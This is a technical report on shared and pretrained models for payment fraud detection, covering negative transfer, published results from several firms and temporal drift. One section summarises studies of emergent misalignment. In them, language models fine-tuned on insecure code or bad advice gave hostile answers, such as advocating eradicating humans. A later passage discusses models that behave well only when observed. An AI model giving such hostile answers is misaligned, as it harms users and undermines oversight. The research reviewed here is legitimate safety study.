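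Simple models take shortcuts too. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites experiments in which decision trees trained on standard collections of network traffic routinely fitted details such as port numbers and subnets, which reveal little about how an attack works. It also cites a survey of 91 studies that attributed near-perfect detection of attacks on connected devices to imbalanced data and biased evaluation. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) warns that many evaluations ignore when traffic was recorded, so models train on traffic from after the attacks they are supposed to detect. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) found that in a widely used collection of VPN traffic, identifiers specific to one application may reveal the correct answer, though the extent varies greatly by application.

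These results show that experts in a neighbouring field often miss shortcuts, but they do not measure how often payment companies do. Most of the affected studies used public or artificial data, often assembled from several sources. A payment company trains on its own traffic and can check a model in live use, which exposes some artefacts quickly. However, its data also come from several sources, including chargebacks, investigators and its own past refusals, and each can leave marks like those that identified the Google Play apps.

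### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Language models provide a more surprising example of narrow training with wide effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specific dataset, in this case about 6,000 programming requests. Each request was answered with code that contained a security hole, with no warning about it.

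The fine-tuned model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

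Betley and colleagues fine-tuned two control models, and neither showed the effect. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on insecure code written for users who said they needed it for a computer security class. The second control is more informative because the code was as insecure as before and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the harmful answers.

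A test of programming skill would not have revealed any of this. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their tasks.

### Similarity or a harmful persona

One explanation is that language models learn many kinds of character from human writing, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthens a malicious one. Several studies support this, having found directions in a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes for a given text) that increase or reduce harmful answers.

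Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this explanation. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most for prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its activations for the training prompts and averaged them into a centre *c*. For each of 822 test prompts with activations *z*, they computed the distance

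d = 1 − cos(z, c)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. In the original models it was only −0.07.

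That correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer. The researchers grouped prompts with similar distances, up to 20 at a time, and averaged their harmfulness, which removes much of the noise. They also used the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, though it appeared in many layers. In three of the four datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset showed no strong link between closeness and open-endedness, so it is the best evidence for their explanation.

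The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and statements of taste as code, and insecure code as advice. Models trained on the code versions gave 52.5% fewer misaligned answers on average than models trained on advice with the same content. This fits the similarity account, since the test questions looked more like requests for advice.

The comparison with a persona is less convincing. Four models instructed to act maliciously showed an average correlation between distance and harm of only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the four values ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the average does not describe a typical model. In one model, the correlation was almost the same with the instructed persona (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

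Changing the activations directly gave stronger evidence against a single malicious direction. The researchers fine-tuned one model on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a direction extracted from that model reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the corresponding direction extracted from a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. At least in this model, the two datasets had not strengthened the same internal feature.

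Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect is partly predictable from a model's activations before fine-tuning, which explained 20–50% of the variation in its later scores across questions. In most cases, the better a model fitted the harmful training data, the more misaligned it became. They also varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a model that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference. In D'Amour and colleagues' results, by contrast, arbitrary choices mattered a great deal. A payments firm could compare several seeds to detect underspecification, but that would not reveal a fault that every run shares.

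Some of the broad misalignment seen after harmful fine-tuning may come from the loss of earlier safety training. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on two sets of harmless but odd data, one with unpopular tastes and the other with scatological themes. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% respectively were misaligned. Any study that reports a rate of 6% after harmful training therefore needs a comparison with training on harmless but odd data. Zhang and colleagues also found broad misalignment after training on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions, although the least popular answers caused more.

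The similarity account is better at predicting where harm will appear than at explaining why it appears at all. A model could become careless on prompts that resemble its training data without becoming hostile, and the persona account is meant to explain the hostility. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) also suggests that a shared topic is not sufficient to cause the harm. Its experiments put bad sports advice in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. When the advice appeared as example answers for the model to continue, human raters judged 26.3% of its answers to other questions misaligned, compared with 1.3% when the same text appeared as a document. The two accounts may well be compatible, with the examples determining the direction of the change and similarity determining how far it spreads.

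### How far the rates depend on the judge

Most of these rates come from a second language model acting as a judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A paper that reports 12% may therefore have found no more misalignment than one that reports 4%.

Comparisons made with a single judge are more reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five different thresholds to 509,453 scored answers. The training it studied reduced misalignment in at least 96% of runs at every threshold, but the average reduction ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points. The disagreement over judges is therefore a reason to doubt the size of emergent misalignment much more than its existence.

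Domingues and colleagues repeat the warning about judges and thresholds, and add that a single rate hides which behaviours changed. Their benchmark, EMERGE, uses 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They applied it to eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For all but one dataset, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls showed almost no effect. If a behaviour's rate rises from *r* to *r′*, the reported shift is

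Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2, because it uses up a fifth of the remaining room.

The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original study, yet their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. The average shift across all datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Overall recall has the same weakness as the misalignment rate, because two fraud models with 60% recall may miss entirely different frauds.

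### What carries over to a fraud score

A fraud head returns one number, so it can't recommend violence or argue for anything. What it has learned affects customers only through whether their payments score above or below the cutoff. The likely counterpart of emergent misalignment is therefore misranking payments in unfamiliar segments, such as a new country or a new kind of merchant, which would be a serious fault but not a change of character.

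The similarity account carries over quite directly. Suppose the backbone is frozen and the fraud head is linear. The firm trains the head on a fraud with embedding *z₁*, to which the head currently gives a probability *p*. One training step of size η then changes the log-odds of fraud for any other payment, with embedding *z₂*, by

η(1 − p) · (z₁ · z₂)

If both embeddings have length 1 and η(1 − p) is 1, a payment with a similarity of 0.8 has its odds of fraud multiplied by 2.2. A payment with a similarity of 0 keeps its old score. Payments by exchange students might have embeddings close to those of the frauds in the earlier example, because exchange students also use new phones at foreign shops. If the training data contain no honest exchange students, no penalty will correct the increase.

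The firm might not notice, because a small segment hardly affects the average. Suppose 950 of 1,000 frauds occur in familiar markets, where the model catches 60%, and the other 50 occur in a new market, where it catches 10%. Overall recall is 57.5%. With 1,000 frauds, chance moves measured recall by about 1.6 points either way, so the firm could easily mistake the 2.5-point difference from 60% for noise.

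When tasks share training, learning one can also affect another. In the designs from Visa and Ant, mislabelled fraud cases could shift another task's predictions for customers with similar histories. This is the closest equivalent in payments to training on insecure code changing a model's answers about other subjects. Revolut's separate corrections prevent this transfer between tasks, but every task still inherits whatever the backbone learned in pretraining.

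The research on goal misgeneralisation applies less well to a fraud model. Langosco and colleagues note that in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, it is difficult to tell whether a model lacks skill or has the wrong aim. A fraud head that ranks foreign merchants too high might be described either way, and the firm would lose the same money. The distinction would be more useful for a system that learned by reinforcement to choose between blocking a payment, requesting a check and retrying it. The research on emergent misalignment would apply more directly to a language model that investigates alerts and writes reports, because its behaviour is open-ended.

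A researcher would need a controlled experiment to show more than misranking. She could fine-tune one copy of a shared payment backbone on labels that wrongly mark one kind of fraud, such as travel fraud, as legitimate, and fine-tune a second copy on the same payments with correct labels. Errors on similar travel payments would be ordinary generalisation. The result would be stronger if the first copy also made errors that benefited thieves in tasks and segments with very different embeddings, across several seeds, and if neither a general loss of accuracy nor training on harmless but unusual payments could explain them. Gupta and colleagues argue that claims about a cause need more support than claims about behaviour. To claim a cause here, the researcher would also have to find an internal feature common to the errors and show that changing it removed them.

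A pattern that looked like concealment could have an ordinary cause. Suppose the model ranked payments accurately when investigators were likely to review them and badly when they were not. Investigators' reviews also supply the labels used in training, so the model would have learned most about the payments they were likely to review. Before concluding that the model behaved well only when observed, the researcher would have to obtain reliable labels for a random sample of the payments that nobody normally reviews, train the model on them and see whether the difference remained.

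## Whether shared training improves or damages fraud detection

Negative transfer is a loss of performance on one task caused by training it together with other tasks or on their data, such as when training a backbone on recommendations or routing makes the fraud score worse. To detect it, a firm has to compare the shared model with a similar network trained on fraud alone, using the same payments. Few published studies do this. Most compare a new shared model with an older specialised one, so any gain could also come from a better architecture, more inputs or more data.

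### How one task can undo another's progress

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a task's penalty, or loss. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. When two tasks share parameters, the simplest approach is to add their gradients and move the parameters in the direction opposite to the sum.

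Suppose a backbone has just two parameters, and the gradients are

g_F = (1, 0) for fraud

g_R = (−2, 1) for recommendations

The fraud loss falls if the first parameter decreases, but the recommendation loss falls if it increases. The sum of the two gradients is (−1, 1), so a step of size 0.01 against it raises the first parameter by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01. The fraud loss rises by 0.01 and the recommendation loss falls by 0.03. The step reduces the total loss by 0.02, as training is meant to, but makes the fraud predictions worse.

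Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative. Here it is 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a remedy called PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_F′ = g_F − (g_F·g_R / g_R·g_R) g_R = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

g_R′ = g_R − (g_R·g_F / g_F·g_F) g_F = (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

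The new sum is (0.2, 1.4). A step of size 0.01 against it lowers the fraud loss by 0.002 and the recommendation loss by 0.010. Both tasks improve, but recommendations improve only a third as much as before.

Conflicting gradients at one training step are weak evidence of negative transfer. When training on the sum of two losses has finished, the two gradients cancel out, so they point in exactly opposite directions even if the shared model does far better on both tasks than separately trained models would. Sharing may also raise the fraud loss on the training payments without harming detection on new ones, for instance if it keeps the network from memorising the shops that thieves used last spring.

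### Choosing weights instead

In the example, the firm could have taken the same step without PCGrad, because multiplying the fraud gradient by 3 and the recommendation gradient by 1.4, then adding the results, also gives (0.2, 1.4). If fraud has a weight of 1, any weight between 0.4 and 0.5 on recommendations lowers both losses. But PCGrad works out new weights at every step, whereas a weighted sum usually keeps the same ones throughout training.

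Fixed task weights often seem to be good enough. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared methods such as PCGrad with weighted sums of the task losses on language and vision tasks. They found that these methods did no better than a weighted sum with well-chosen weights. A weighted sum also takes less computation per step, because PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every task, but finding good weights can take several training runs.

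Payment research from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to think otherwise, though the evidence is only indirect. Han and colleagues tested MMPareto, a method that balances conflicting gradients, as a way to combine a fraud model's different kinds of input. On a sample of Ant's payments, it raised recall at a 1% budget by 0.50 percentage points over a reference model, while simply joining the inputs end to end raised it by 1.99 points. On three other datasets, the two methods were within half a point of each other. Ant's own design, which gives tasks their own routes through the network, gained 5.44 points on the company's payments. However, the conflicts in this test were between kinds of input, not between fraud and another task.

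Methods such as PCGrad do not determine how much fraud a firm should accept in return for better recommendations. If the two tasks' gradients are exactly opposed, PCGrad reduces both to zero and training stops at whatever point it has reached. Someone still has to set the priority, as Visa did by making one task dominant.

### Visa's four ways of training

*TREASURE* contains the most direct published test of whether shared training helps detect suspicious payments. Visa trained two single-purpose models, one to detect abnormal behaviour and one to predict the next merchant, and three models on all the targets together, with different weights on the losses. The first column of results shows each model's score for abnormal behaviour divided by the score of Visa's deployed system.

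| Training | Abnormal behaviour | Next merchant predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two single-purpose models | 1.96 | 12.48% |
| Shared, losses simply added | 1.88 | 13.06% |
| Shared, losses contribute equally | 0.18 | 12.35% |
| Shared, other losses capped | 2.12 | 14.21% |

Simply adding the two tasks' losses made merchant predictions more accurate than those of the single-purpose model, but lowered the score for abnormal behaviour by 4%. A firm that looked only at merchant predictions would have concluded that sharing worked.

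Capping the losses improved both tasks. If L_A is the loss for the abnormal-behaviour flag and L₁ to Lₙ are the others, Visa minimises

L = L_A + (1/n) Σ min(Lᵢ, Lᵢ · L̂_A / L̂ᵢ)

A hat marks a value that the training algorithm treats as a constant, so the algorithm can't lower the total by changing the scaling factor. The formula leaves losses below L_A unchanged and caps larger ones at L_A.

Suppose the flag has a loss of 0.02, the merchant 3.00, the country 1.00 and an easier attribute 0.01. These losses sum to 4.03, and the flag contributes 0.5% of the total. Under the capping formula, the merchant and the country each count as 0.02 and the easier attribute as 0.01. The average of these three is 0.0167, and it can never exceed the flag's loss. The total is now 0.0367, and the flag contributes 55% of it. The merchant's gradient shrinks by a factor of 150, and averaging over the three attributes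 divides it by another 3.

The result for equal contributions is harder to explain. With the same four losses, the flag would contribute 25% of the total, far more than under simple addition, yet this model scored less than a fifth as much as the deployed system. Visa suggests that tying the other losses to the flag makes the model more sensitive to anomalies, but that does not explain why equal contributions did so much worse than adding the losses. Visa does not give the weights it used, so any explanation is a guess, but it may have equalised the losses by dividing each by its current value. If so, the flag's gradient would grow most in batches where its loss was already small. For example, the loss might be 0.001 in a batch of ordinary payments, which would multiply the gradient by 1,000, and 0.05 in a batch with an abnormal payment, which would multiply it by only 20. The model would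 then learn mainly to classify every payment as normal.

### How much of Visa's gain came from sharing

The shared model outperformed the deployed system by 111%. Most of this improvement did not require shared training, because the single-purpose model already outperformed the deployed system by 96%. It is fairer to compare the shared model with the single-purpose model, which it outperformed by 8% (2.12 against 1.96). These two models differ mainly in what Visa trained them to predict, so this comparison separates the effect of shared training from most of the other changes.

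The architecture made a larger difference. Visa also built versions of the shared model that replaced the transformer with an older sequence network, either an LSTM or a GRU. These scored 1.44 and 1.40, so a transformer trained for one purpose did much better than an older network trained for many. Performance also rose as Visa trained on data from more cardholders, so a shared model could beat a specialised one simply because it was trained on more payments.

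An improvement of 8% is small enough that it could be due to chance. Visa reports one result for each model and does not show how much the score would vary if it trained the same model again. It also tried three ways of weighting the shared model's losses, which gave that model three chances to score well by chance. The merchant result is a little more convincing because the improvement was 14%, but it has the same weakness.

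Visa also ran the test offline, on past payments from the final month of its data, so no model's decisions affected what happened next. The company measured abnormal behaviour with an undisclosed in-house metric, so a score of 2.12 does not necessarily mean that the model found twice as many cases. Visa defines the flag as whether a payment should count as part of the user's normal behaviour, which is not the same as whether it is fraudulent. An honest customer's first safari may be labelled abnormal, while a thief's purchase at the victim's usual supermarket might be labelled normal. The experiment is good evidence that the weights on the losses can turn a benefit into serious damage, but weaker evidence that shared training helps to catch fraud.

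### Revolut's gains against two baselines

Revolut uses separate corrections for each task, so the labelled tasks don't conflict. Its results therefore address a different question, whether a broadly pretrained backbone is a better starting point for fraud detection.

Ostroukhov and colleagues report that the largest version of PRAGMA had 64.7% higher fraud recall and 16.7% higher precision than the bank's task-specific model. In *Inside PRAGMA*, a commentator on the paper wrote that its chart of gains across tasks "reads like a marketing slide".

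The two percentages also imply that PRAGMA flagged more payments. The number of payments a model flags equals the number of frauds it catches divided by its precision, so it rose by a factor of 1.647 / 1.167, or about 1.41. Suppose the old model flagged 1,000 payments, of which 200 were fraudulent. PRAGMA would then flag about 1,411, of which 329 would be fraudulent and 1,082 honest. It would catch 129 more frauds but also flag 282 more honest payments. If the bank had limited both models to the same number of flagged payments, recall would have risen less.

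In a more informative comparison, Ostroukhov and colleagues tested the pretrained 100-million-parameter network against the same network trained from scratch for each task. The pretrained network had 17.0% higher fraud recall and 8.0% higher precision. Its recall was 66.4% higher than the old fraud model's.

Suppose the old model caught 30% of the fraud. The pretrained network would then catch about 50%, and the network trained from scratch about 43%. Of the 20-point improvement, about 13 points would come from the new network and its richer inputs, and about 7 from pretraining. A specialised fraud model with the same architecture and inputs could also have achieved the 13-point improvement.

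Even those 7 points may not all come from pretraining. The researchers trained every parameter of the network that started from scratch, but only small corrections to the pretrained one, and adjusting fewer parameters can itself reduce overfitting when labels are scarce. They also don't report how much the results varied between runs. Pretraining uses no task labels, so the comparison shows the benefit of learning from many users' histories, but not that learning to predict loan defaults helps detect fraud.

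Pretraining helped some tasks much more than others. Compared with training from scratch, it raised average precision by 18.6% for predicting who would open a message about an abandoned credit application, a task with very few examples. For recognising recurring payments, it raised a combined score of precision and recall by 0.6%. This is consistent with pretraining mainly making up for missing labels, although the tasks differ in other ways and use different measures.

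A bigger backbone did not consistently improve fraud detection. Recall was 33.4% higher than the old model's with 10 million parameters, 66.4% higher with 100 million and 64.7% higher with a billion. The largest version had the best precision, so it may simply have a different balance between missed fraud and false alarms.

### Money laundering and the missing links

PRAGMA did much worse than the bank's existing model at detecting money laundering. The researchers measured F0.5, which combines precision P and recall R but gives precision more weight:

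F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

PRAGMA's F0.5 score was 47.1% lower than the existing model's. For example, if the existing model had 60% precision and 40% recall, its F0.5 would be 0.545. PRAGMA's would be 0.289, about the same as a model with 30% precision and 25% recall.

The main reason seems to be that PRAGMA reads each customer's history separately. Suppose a launderer sends €900 to each of twenty Revolut accounts, and each account forwards the money to the same person abroad. Each history contains one transfer in and one transfer out, as many honest customers' histories do. If the sender and the final recipient both bank elsewhere, Revolut can see the pattern only by comparing the twenty accounts. The existing model has inputs that combine records from different accounts. Ostroukhov and colleagues add that the bank had enough money-laundering data for the existing model to learn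 well without pretraining.

This is poor evidence of negative transfer, because PRAGMA lacked information that the competing model had. It would still have lacked that information if Revolut had trained it only on money laundering.

The test also put PRAGMA at a disadvantage because the researchers froze the backbone and trained only a linear probe on its embeddings, whereas the fraud results come from a backbone adapted with low-rank corrections. For fraud, these corrections gave the largest version 23.8% higher precision and 13.3% higher recall than a probe, so they might have narrowed the gap on money laundering too. But PRAGMA's score would have had to rise by 89% to match the existing model, and the largest gain from these corrections on any of the six main tasks, for that size of model, was 68.1%. This comparison is rough because the measures differ. The corrections change how the network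 summarises one customer's history, and they cannot add information about what nineteen other customers did.

### Pretraining on one merchant's payments to protect another

Ant's experiments show more clearly what a pretrained backbone contributes, because several of them keep the network, the labels and the amount of training the same. In one, Han and colleagues adapted a pretrained backbone to a business whose payment histories were absent from its pretraining data. The adapted model did 34.5% better on an undisclosed business metric than the same network trained from scratch. The gain was still 34.2% when they removed the accounts with the most fraud, so it did not come from a few bad accounts.

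The researchers then varied where the pretraining data came from. Merchant A is a global online marketplace, while "Merchant B" is really a group of merchants in online shopping, travel, games and other industries. They pretrained one backbone on A's histories, one on B's and one on an equal mixture. They then adapted each to detect fraud at A or B, using 10% or 25% of that merchant's labels. These are the results for recall at a 0.5% budget:

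| Pretraining data | Fraud at A, 10% of labels | Fraud at A, 25% | Fraud at B, 10% | Fraud at B, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.79% | 5.68% | 4.67% | 5.04% |
| A only | 5.97% | 7.85% | 8.67% | 6.94% |
| B only | 5.96% | 8.70% | 6.13% | 7.86% |
| A and B | 6.46% | 7.98% | 7.15% | 9.05% |

Every pretrained backbone beat the network trained from scratch in all four columns, and the same was true for average precision. Pretraining on the other merchant's histories sometimes worked better than pretraining on the merchant's own. With 10% of B's labels, a backbone pretrained on A caught 8.67% of the fraud at B, compared with 6.13% for one pretrained on B. Han and colleagues attribute this to the length of the histories, which average 29.5 events at A and 7.8 at B.

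Mixing the two merchants' data was less reliable. It gave the highest recall in two columns, but a single merchant's data did better in the other two. With 10% of the labels, the mixture had lower average precision than either merchant's data alone, for both A and B. At B, it scored 0.43%, compared with 0.49% for B's histories and 0.58% for A's.

Much of this could be chance. Han and colleagues do not report variation between runs for this experiment, but they do for a closely related one with the same merchants and share of labels. In that experiment, the pretrained model's recall at B had a standard deviation of 1.85 percentage points across three runs. The mixture's recall at B with 10% of the labels was 1.52 points below that of A's histories, which is less than that standard deviation. The difference in average precision is harder to attribute to chance, because at 0.15 percentage points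 it was about twice the standard deviation of 0.07. But comparing this many pairs of results is likely to produce an occasional large difference by chance.

The advantage over training from scratch looks better supported. At B with 10% of the labels, A's histories raised recall by 4.0 points, roughly twice the larger standard deviation. The improvement also appeared with every source of data, at both merchants and with both shares of labels.

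Even if the mixture really was worse, that would not show that pooling data does harm. All three backbones got the same amount of training, so the mixed one got only half of its training from each merchant. A payment company that pools data usually adds the second merchant's histories to the first's and trains for longer. The experiment shows which data work best for a fixed amount of training, but not what a larger pool would achieve.

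### When pretraining did harm

The clearest sign of negative transfer in Ant's results comes from changing the pretraining objective. The researchers pretrained the same encoder with four different label-free objectives, using the same data and training budget, then adapted each network with all the fraud labels. One objective was a version of CoLES, which compares slices of customers' histories.

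At Merchant B, the network pretrained with CoLES had an average precision of 0.39%, compared with 0.64% for the network trained from scratch. The standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.08 points, so the difference was about three times the larger standard deviation. Pretraining with CoLES also lowered recall at a 0.5% budget from 8.11% to 6.10%. With the same data and labels, Ant's own objective raised recall to 14.34%.

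Short histories might explain part of the damage. At Merchant B, 77% of the payments that Ant scored had no earlier history, and a history of eight events leaves CoLES little to cut into slices. At Merchant A, where histories are longer, CoLES did slightly better than training from scratch. Ant also had more reason to tune its own objective than its competitors', so the gap between CoLES and Ant's objective may be overstated, but that would not explain why CoLES did worse than no pretraining at Merchant B.

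A firm can't assume that pretraining is harmless just because it adds information. It has to keep comparing the pretrained network with one trained from scratch, even if pretraining helped for the first few merchants.

### Ant's live trial

Ant's randomised trial is the best evidence that a payment foundation model catches more fraud in practice. From June 8 to October 14, 2026, the company randomly assigned payments to the Antom model or to one of two models already in production. One was XGB-Online, the boosted-tree model, which Ant refits periodically. The other was a neural network for tabular data, similar to the published SAINT design.

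Until August 2, the three models scored payments but blocked none, so Ant could see which payments turned out to be fraudulent, including those a model would have stopped. This largely avoids the problem of selective labels, although other controls may have blocked some payments. The 0.5% of payments that each model scored highest contained 29.79% of the fraud for Antom, 16.52% for the SAINT-style network and 7.39% for XGB-Online.

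From August 3, each model's scores led to real decisions under the same policies and 0.5% budget. On the Antom platform, the value of chargebacks as a share of successful payments was 28.28% lower with the Antom model than with XGB-Online. Traffic shares had shifted briefly during the trial, so Han and colleagues also weighted all three models by the same distribution of dates, which reduced the difference to 26.09%. The 37.88% fall in the loss rate mentioned earlier covers several payment businesses and is net of money Ant recovered by contesting disputes. The 26.09% figure is a better guide to what the model achieved on one platform because it comes from the more closely matched comparison.

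Quadrupling recall cut chargebacks by only about a quarter. This may be partly because recall here is based on the number of payments and the chargeback rate on their value, so catching many small frauds raises recall far more than it lowers the chargeback rate. Other fraud controls also remained in place and may have stopped some of the payments that XGB-Online missed.

The saving from using Antom for every payment could be smaller than the trial suggests. Thieves whose payments fail often try again within minutes. If each attempt is randomly assigned to a model, about 70% of the retries that Antom causes go to the other two models, and any resulting losses are counted as theirs. If Antom handled every payment, it would have to handle all of those retries too. Assigning each card or device to a single model would reduce this problem, although a thief can change both.

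Random assignment makes it very likely that Antom caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. Antom differs from XGB-Online in its architecture and in its use of pretraining, auxiliary tasks and information about links between users. The trial didn't include a version of Antom trained only on fraud. The older SAINT-style network had an 18.18% lower loss rate than XGB-Online, so a good part of the gain was available without Antom.

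An offline test suggests that the model's inputs strongly affect how much fraud it catches. Using tabular data, transaction histories and links between users, the model caught 10.08% of the fraud in a sample of Ant's payments when flagging 0.5% of them. It caught 5.53% without the links and 1.79% without the histories. These differences are imprecise because the 10.08% figure had a standard deviation of 3.24 points. With only tabular data, the model caught 0.33%, less than the 0.5% expected from flagging payments at random, so this version is a poor stand-in for a well-built tabular model. A specialised fraud model could also use all three kinds of input.

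### JPMorganChase's headline figures

JPMorganChase trained its shared model on up to 400 billion tokens of card, ACH and wire transactions, according to PYMNTS. Compared with the bank's task-specific models, the shared model was better at detecting card and ACH fraud, and it improved predictions about retrying payments by 22.8%.

The 85.5% figure for card fraud is relative and an upper limit ("up to"). If it refers to recall, it could mean a rise from 10% to about 19%, or from 50% to about 93%. The headline comparison also doesn't separate the effect of shared training from the other advantages a large new model has over older ones. To isolate that effect, the bank would have to train the same network on the same transactions for card fraud alone, and test both versions at the same alert limit.

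Still, it is encouraging that fraud detection and retry predictions both improved, since a firm might fear that improving one would worsen the other. Ant has a similar result for payment routing, where further training raised the payment success rate by 2.16% relative to the company's deployed model. But Han and colleagues do not report fraud recall before and after that training, so it is unclear whether learning to route payments made the model worse at detecting fraud.

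## Whether the model holds when fraud changes or attackers adapt

A model that catches more fraud than other models this summer may not do so next winter. Customers change their habits when Christmas approaches or a new travel app becomes popular. The mix of fraud also changes, for instance when thieves switch from testing stolen cards to taking over accounts. Some thieves also respond to the model itself by noticing which payments it refuses and changing their next ones. A firm can use past payments to estimate how well a model handles new habits and a new mix of fraud, but it can learn much less from them about how thieves would respond to a model it has not yet used.

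### What a random split hides

Let *x* be the details of a payment and *y* be whether it was fraudulent. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of payments, while P(y | x), the chance of fraud given the details, stays the same. For example, customers might shop more at night while night-time payments remain as risky as before. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), as when thieves switch from foreign shops to domestic ones. Thieves also cause concept drift when they adapt to the model, but the direction of that drift depends on the model, because they avoid whatever it stops.

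Many researchers test a model by shuffling their data and holding back, say, a fifth. Suppose a gang carried out 50 similar frauds in November. About 40 go into the training data and 10 into the test, so the model can learn from the 40 to recognise the 10. In real use, it would have had no examples of these frauds when the first one occurred. Transactions from the Christmas rush also end up in both the training and test data.

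If the firm instead trains on January to September and tests on October to December, both the gang and the rush are new to the model. When training, the firm also has to leave out any chargebacks that arrived after September, because a model trained on October 1 could not have used them.

Even this split doesn't show how thieves would respond to the new model, because the thieves in the October to December data were trying to get past the old one. If the new model would have refused a payment that the old one approved, nobody knows what the thief would have tried next.

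### Malware detectors tested in order of time

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much splitting training and test data at random can overstate a security classifier's performance. They tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With the three years mixed at random, DREBIN's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. When the researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

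Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split puts variants from the same family in both the training and test data, as with the gang's 50 frauds. The dates of the harmless examples also matter. When the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods, DREBIN scored 0.77, perhaps because it had partly learned to tell old apps from new ones. A payment company could make the same mistake by combining last year's confirmed frauds with this month's legitimate payments.

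An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline completely. When 90% of the apps in both the training and test data were malware, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96, even when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. But a program that called every app malicious would have scored 0.95, with 90% precision and 100% recall.

Retraining helps only for a while. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors for web addresses that malware generates automatically. Models trained on 2023 data had fairly low error rates at first but deteriorated rapidly on addresses from one or two years later. The extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform unevenly over time even with retraining.

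### How much fraud models decay

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random and time-ordered tests on 284,000 card payments, using equal amounts of training data. The random test overstated AUROC by 0.013 on the full set and by 0.12 on a sample of 20,000. The full set matches the size of a popular European dataset that covers only two days, which leaves little time for fraud to change. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however researchers split it.

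The choice of test period also matters. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements. AUROC was about 0.014 higher on a random split than on one later day, but differed by 0.001 or less on another. A firm that tests on only one later period may therefore happen to choose an easy one.

*Drift Happens* (2026) recommends a table that combines several training cut-offs with several test periods. For a fraud model, recall might look like this:

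| Training data up to | Tested on April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| June | | 58% | 50% |
| September | | | 57% |

The March model's recall falls by 15 points between spring and autumn. A model trained up to September catches 57% of fraud in the autumn, so about 12 of the 15 points are due to the March model's age. Retraining would not recover the other 3, because the autumn's fraud is harder to catch.

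Two studies tested fraud models on later payments from IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on fraud labels from the first 60% of the payments and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054. In each window, more than half of the 376 inputs had a significantly different distribution from the training period, but the model's AUROC did not fall significantly. In *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026), the AUROC of boosted trees fell by 0.0017 in a later period, while that of an LSTM, which reads sequences, fell by 0.0626. The paper attributes the larger fall to changes over time in the patterns of successive payments. Payment backbones also read sequences, though their design is newer.

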